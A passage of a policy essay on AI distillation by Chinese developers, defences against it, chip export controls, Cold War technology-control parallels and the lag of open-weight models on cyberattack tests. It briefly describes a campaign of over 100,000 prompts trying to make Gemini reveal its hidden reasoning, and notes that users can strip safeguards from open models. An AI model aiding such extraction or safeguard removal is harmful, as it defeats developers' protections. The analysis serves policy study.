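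Copied answers also seem too few to have played more than a limited role. DeepSeek trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of copied answers would have been less than 0.1% of the training data. That much text can teach a model how to solve problems or use software tools, as the R1 experiment showed, but it can hardly supply the general knowledge that a base model gets from training on a large part of the internet.

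DeepSeek also showed that reasoning can improve without a reasoning model as a teacher. Reinforcement learning alone raised its base model's score on the AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because the base model might already have absorbed OpenAI's answers from the web, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on an Alibaba model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model. The Alibaba model scored 22.3% on the AIME after this training, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fully trained version. This gain is much smaller, but it cannot have come from copied reasoning.

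The evidence for a large effect is stronger for 2026. The agencies alleged that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. By late October, K3 had scored 158 on the same index, against 163 for Fable 5. The best American score had risen by about 21 points in the 17 months before Fable 5's release, so a five-point gap equals about four months of American progress. Four months is a short lag for a company with far fewer chips than its competitors, and training on Fable 5's answers may well have helped.

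Distillation has probably saved the leading Chinese developers months of work on particular skills, especially coding and using software tools. The evidence does not support the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of what these companies do. They trained their own base models, and DeepSeek's published methods worked without a teacher model.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

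The simplest defence is to show customers less of the model's output. Companies replace the model's full reasoning with a summary, which gives copiers less to train on but also makes it harder for honest users to check how the model reached its answer. Copiers try to get around the summaries. Google Cloud described one attempt that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google's systems detected the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning.

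Developers also look for copiers among their customers. A single request from a copier usually looks innocent, so Anthropic searches for patterns, such as huge numbers of similar requests from many linked accounts that target the same skill. Legitimate work, such as a university testing a model on thousands of mathematics problems, could produce a similar pattern. The three agencies advised developers to share what they find, because a company that loses access to one model can switch to another. DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026).

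The most contentious advice from the NSA, CISA and FBI was to "subtly alter" the answers that suspected copiers receive, so that they gain less from training on them. The CIA did something similar when it let Soviet collectors obtain flawed goods, but it knew from Vetrov's documents what the Soviets wanted to steal, while an AI company has to guess which of its customers are copying.

Even a good detector would wrongly flag many honest users. Suppose 1,000 of a company's one million accounts belong to copiers, and its detector flags 90% of the copiers but only 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 copiers and 9,990 honest users, so about 92% of the accounts receiving altered answers would belong to honest users. The company could reduce this share by altering answers only when several signs of copying coincide, but it would then miss more copiers. Resellers make the problem worse because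 their ordinary customers share accounts with copiers.

How much this hurts an honest user depends on the alteration. Shortening the explanation but leaving the answer correct would do little more than annoy the user. Wrong answers would harm copiers more but could also mislead a doctor or an engineer. Copiers can protect themselves by checking what they collect, and the agencies reported that the Chinese companies had developed sophisticated ways of detecting such countermeasures. Mathematical answers and code are easy to check, so the alterations would work best on questions whose answers are hard to verify, where honest users would also be least likely to notice an error.

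Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make its models' answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. If such safeguards work, a company could apply them to everyone without having to identify the copiers.

### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

Safeguards against distillation seem to have had some effect by late 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by 26 November. One unnamed person familiar with the matter partly attributed the delay to increasingly effective safeguards.

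Z.AI had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of 2026, only about a month late. The new American rule on renting chips abroad could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November, the company released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with a quarter as many parameters as GLM-5.5. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size.

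Moonshot was more worried about chips. It usually puts out a major release every six months, and people familiar with its plans told The Business Times that it expected the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. At 12 months, its newest model would be six months old on average, instead of three.

These reports rely on anonymous sources, who may have wanted to excuse a late product or show that American policy was doing harm. Moonshot's figure is also a forecast that assumes a complete loss of overseas compute, which may not happen. The reports provide limited evidence that losing compute would delay a Chinese developer more than losing access to a teacher model. A developer needs enough compute to make much use of a teacher's answers, but it can still use reinforcement learning without a teacher, though that takes more compute.

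## What the Cold War record is used to argue about AI nonproliferation

AI nonproliferation policy aims to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading to more states or groups. Opponents of controls cite CoCom's leaks and quarrels, while some supporters cite uranium controls as a model.

Both camps often conflate the aim of keeping a lead over a rival state, in practice China, with the aim of keeping small groups, such as terrorists, from using AI to make a weapon or attack a power grid. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and government institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern.

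CoCom served only the first aim, maintaining a lead. A lead is relative, so the United States can hold one for decades if it keeps improving. But a group that wants to black out a city only needs a model good enough for that job, even if better ones exist elsewhere.

### Lind and Mastanduno's warning

*Hard Then, Harder Now* gives the most thorough argument based on CoCom's record. Lind and Mastanduno expect today's controls to spread, leak and strain alliances, as CoCom's did, and they think China will cope better than the Soviet Union did.

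The Biden administration promised a "high fence" around a "small yard", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Lind and Mastanduno argue that such controls expand because civilian and military industry overlap, governments use controls to punish unrelated behaviour, and politicians compete to look tough. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Washington restricted six Chinese aerospace firms. Later that year it extended its chip licensing rules to 43 more countries.

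But controls also shrink. CoCom's embargo list shrank by nearly half between 1952 and 1976, and since 2025 Washington has dropped most of the AI Diffusion Rule and agreed to let China buy the H200. Lind and Mastanduno report that Washington also allowed H20 sales again in 2025, apparently in exchange for Chinese minerals. Such swings may do more harm than steadily expanding controls, because they encourage the rival to bargain and give its companies time to stockpile.

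On leaks, they cite American officials who say that a Chinese buyer can set up a shell company within days, while investigators can take years to expose one. Controls do leak, but their effect depends on how much gets through and at what price. Smuggled chips made up only about a sixth of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate for China. Galeev and Sastry wrote of the Cold War embargo, which also leaked, that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", though they also called its results mixed. They report that Soviet organisations wasted much of what got through. A truck plant, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all tried to get the same IBM computer.

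The allies' worst quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and European governments told the companies to ignore Washington. Margaret Thatcher said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than a tenth of the allies' total, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding minerals.

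CoCom outlived the pipeline dispute by more than a decade, and its members tightened their controls during the 1980s. The danger to alliances also depends on what Washington asks for. An embargo on EUV machines needs only the Netherlands to agree, but a broad embargo needs a dozen governments. This supports Lind and Mastanduno's advice to control only a small set of technologies. They also advise against reviving CoCom, because a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides. Galeev and Sastry, by contrast, consider joint enforcement essential and favour a registry that tracks each chip.

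Lind and Mastanduno's best argument is about absorptive capacity, a country's ability to put foreign technology to use. Soviet managers once made British exporters expand the instruction "open valve A" to tell the operator to use both hands and turn it three times counterclockwise. Chinese companies, by contrast, mastered foreign solar and battery technology so well that they now supply about 80% of the world's solar cell exports and 80% of its lithium-ion batteries.

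This difference weakens the case for controls less than it seems to. A competent country finds substitutes sooner, so an embargo on it probably won't work for as long. But such a country would also have made good use of whatever it was denied, so each missing chip sets it back more. The Soviet Union might well have left the same chip unused. Lind and Mastanduno also treat DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that controls were failing, but DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Nvidia had sold to China legally. R1 is therefore better evidence of a badly drawn rule than of how China would manage without American chips.

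### Are AI chips like uranium?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

The paper aims its nonproliferation policy at terrorists and small pariah states. It predicts that the great powers will restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might bring total dominance. It calls it implausible that American companies could keep their models safe from Chinese espionage, partly because more than a tenth of the researchers at most of these companies are Chinese nationals. Driving those researchers out would send their skills abroad. The paper therefore gives only limited support to an embargo meant to hold China back, though it calls for a crackdown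 on smuggling.

Under the plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, anyone selling high-end chips would need a licence naming the buyer and would have to report later transfers. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. A chip can also calculate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places, which is usually enough to identify the country. It could then shut down if someone had moved it illegally, or if it failed to receive a regular authorisation code. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that such locks would be imperfect, but the locks would give governments some power to recall exported chips, which they lack today.

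The comparison with uranium holds in some respects. AI chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, very few companies can make them, and having more of them makes a developer more capable. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its test scores. But a correlation can be that high across models whose compute differs by many factors of ten and still be of little use for comparing two models whose compute differs by a factor of three.

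The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails mainly because a model can be copied. Every atomic bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas a model has to be trained only once. Training takes an enormous amount of compute, but anyone who has the parameters can then run the model with far less.

Physics also sets a fairly stable minimum of nuclear material for a bomb of a given design, whereas better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given AI capability, as Z.AI's claims for GLM-5.4 suggest. A limit on chips that would stop a dangerous project this year might therefore fail to stop the same project in three years. Chips also have millions of ordinary buyers, while enriched uranium has few, so inspectors would have to sort through much more legitimate trade.

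The nuclear record offers two precedents. Groves's attempt to monopolise uranium delayed Stalin by perhaps a year or two. Later controls on fissile material had a more modest aim, and no terrorist group has ever built an atomic bomb. Those controls had a great advantage because a group without plutonium or enriched uranium would need a large industrial plant to make it. The equivalent step in AI is training the model, which users of a published model can skip.

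### Copying a file and running it

Tupolev needed more than 900 factories and institutes to copy the B-29. Copying a model's parameters takes a hard drive and some patience.

Running the copy takes compute, but how much depends on the purpose. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in half a byte, takes up 500 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so seven could hold the model, and a standard server has eight. The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies applies above roughly 760 H100s, or 95 such servers. That threshold, designed to slow a Chinese developer, is far too high to stop a small group from running one copy. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models are small enough for a personal device.

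A government that wants millions of copies at work in its army, offices and laboratories still needs large data centres. The two aims therefore come apart:

| | Lead over a rival state | Keeping capabilities from small groups |
|---|---|---|
| What matters | The size of the gap | Whether a dangerous level is within reach |
| Compute needed | Many large data centres | Perhaps one server |
| Effect of chip controls | Slower training, fewer copies running | Little, once a capable model is public |
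| Effect of an open release | The rival may save some months | Anyone can keep the model for good |

Weak absorptive capacity held the Soviet Union back because Soviet factories still had to make the product from a stolen sample or drawing. Someone who downloads a model gets the finished product, and can also use the model to learn how to install and run it and to correct mistakes. In the Bucy Report's terms, the user gets the product and the teaching together. Gilli and Gilli's argument that modern weapons have become too complex to imitate does not apply here either, because even a group that could never have trained the model can run it without imitating anything.

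Absorptive capacity still matters where an attacker has to make something physical. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people in 1995, and argue that AI could help a similar group do far worse. They describe the cult's expertise as limited, but the cult had trained chemists and its own plant. Good advice would have solved some of its problems but not others, such as handling the chemicals. Software attacks don't require physical production, so attackers' lack of skill protects the public least against them.

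### Hosted models and the sale of answers

An AI company that runs its model on its own computers can close a customer's account at once. The United States had no such power over the American bombers that the Soviet Union kept after they landed on its territory. After the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that American developers' flagship products "can be suspended with little warning", which is alarming for their customers.

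Copiers who lose access to a model keep the answers they have already saved, and they can regain access through resellers. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. The Soviet bloc's easy access to IBM's software fits that pattern.

The US Air Force could use the B-29 without giving one to the Soviet Union, but an AI company makes money by giving strangers its model's answers, which are what a copier wants. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. An AI company can reduce its exposure by accepting fewer customers or showing them less, but either way it gives up some of the product's value.

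Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, proposes punishing fraud rather than banning distillation itself. He argues that a ban would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He would sanction companies that use networks of fake accounts, which could cut them off from American cloud services, investors and Western business customers. Before that, he wants a government body to learn to verify the accusations independently, since the evidence so far has come from the companies making them. He expects these measures to "slow, not stop" Chinese progress, and he gives the main responsibility to the American companies, whose defences he calls "embarrassingly porous".

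Fedasiuk thinks trade secret law best fits his legal case, but the Institute for Law & AI considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current law. The institute sees a better case where the copying involved false identities used to get around access limits, which is the conduct Fedasiuk most wants to punish.

Another objection, from an analysis in Lawfare, is that tighter controls make Chinese companies more dependent on their government for resources, which gives them more reason to follow its priorities. That may be true, and the Cold War record is also discouraging, since Western expulsions and seizures in the 1980s did not reduce the Soviet bloc's overall collection effort. But Moonshot and Alibaba, unlike the KGB, are trying hard to win Western customers, so the threat of sanctions could influence them more than it influenced Directorate T.

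None of this would stop small groups from using a model that a Chinese company has already published. Fedasiuk himself says open weights "cannot be unreleased".

### How far behind are the open models?

Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models did about as well on its cyberattack tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's data analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a similar figure for Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

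A later test gave a similar result. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The AI Security Institute reported that the model performed comparably on three simulated networks to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model got through the institute's hardest network.

Even a steady gap gives little protection when the best models improve this quickly. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, in which the testers had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The institute had switched off their safeguards for the test. If the recent gap holds, anyone may be able to download a model with similar skill in the first half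 of 2027, and users can remove an open model's safeguards themselves.

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so the United States cannot achieve the second aim alone. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but not after a developer has chosen to publish a model's parameters.

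Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on publishing any model as capable as an expert virologist, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. The precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Violations of a publishing ban would be easier to detect, since publication is public, but by then the model could not be recalled.

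Rivals can still reach such an agreement. Washington and Moscow both backed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, while CoCom was still restricting trade between their blocs. Although they wanted to deny each other an advantage, both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. China has a similar interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists. But Chinese companies attract customers abroad by publishing models for free, so Beijing would give up a commercial advantage by restricting them.

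### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences beyond nonproliferation and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. They call resilience, a society's ability to withstand an attack or accident and recover from it, the most neglected defence and say it must become central.

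*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Those technologies transformed society, and people managed the dangers mostly by adapting to them, whereas the world relied much more on restricting access to manage the dangers of uranium.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a way to choose between the two. They argue that a technology should spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put AI for biology and for attacks on infrastructure in the second group. Many viruses still have no cure, and the software that runs water and power systems can go unrepaired for years.

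These facts also strengthen the case for resilience. If open models trail by months and repairs take years, restricting access cannot protect the water system by itself. The two sides partly agree on this. Kapoor and colleagues write that slowing change can help gain valuable time, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution but gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. They disagree mostly about priorities and about how long access to the most dangerous models can stay restricted.

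During the Cold War, determined states usually got the technology they were denied in the end, but small groups did not get nuclear weapons. Neither result is strong evidence about how a weapon that fits on a hard drive would spread, so the record doesn't settle the disagreement over AI nonproliferation.

### What is a delay of months worth?

For the danger from small groups, a delay is worth as much as defenders do with it. Suppose a new closed model can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, and defenders start work on the day it comes out. The hospitals are exposed from the day an equally good open model appears until they have fixed the flaw:

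Months exposed = time to fix − lag (or zero, if the fix comes first)

| Time to fix | Exposed, with a lag of 6 months | Exposed, with a lag of 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | 0 |
| 9 months | 3 | 0 |
| 18 months | 12 | 9 |

In this invented example, three extra months of lag make no difference to the quickest hospitals, fully protect those that need nine months to fix the flaw, and cut the slowest hospitals' exposure by a quarter. Fixing the flaw three months faster would have the same effect as delaying the open model by three months, and defenders can work on faster fixes without Beijing's consent.

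The calculation assumes that defenders hear about the danger immediately and can use the new model themselves. If they start six months late, a six-month lag gives them no time to prepare. The calculation also leaves out attackers who get into the closed model, and dangers with no fix, for which the best use of the time may be to stockpile masks or improve outbreak detection.

Keeping a lead over a rival state is different, because the delay lasts as long as the leader keeps advancing. Just Security, an online journal, puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months and attributes it partly to the American advantage in compute. A seven-month lead in models is useful only to a country that adopts them quickly. The Soviet Union made up for part of its lag in computing by getting new technology into its weapons sooner. If the American armed forces take a year longer than China's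 to adopt new models, they will be using older models than China's forces despite the American lead.
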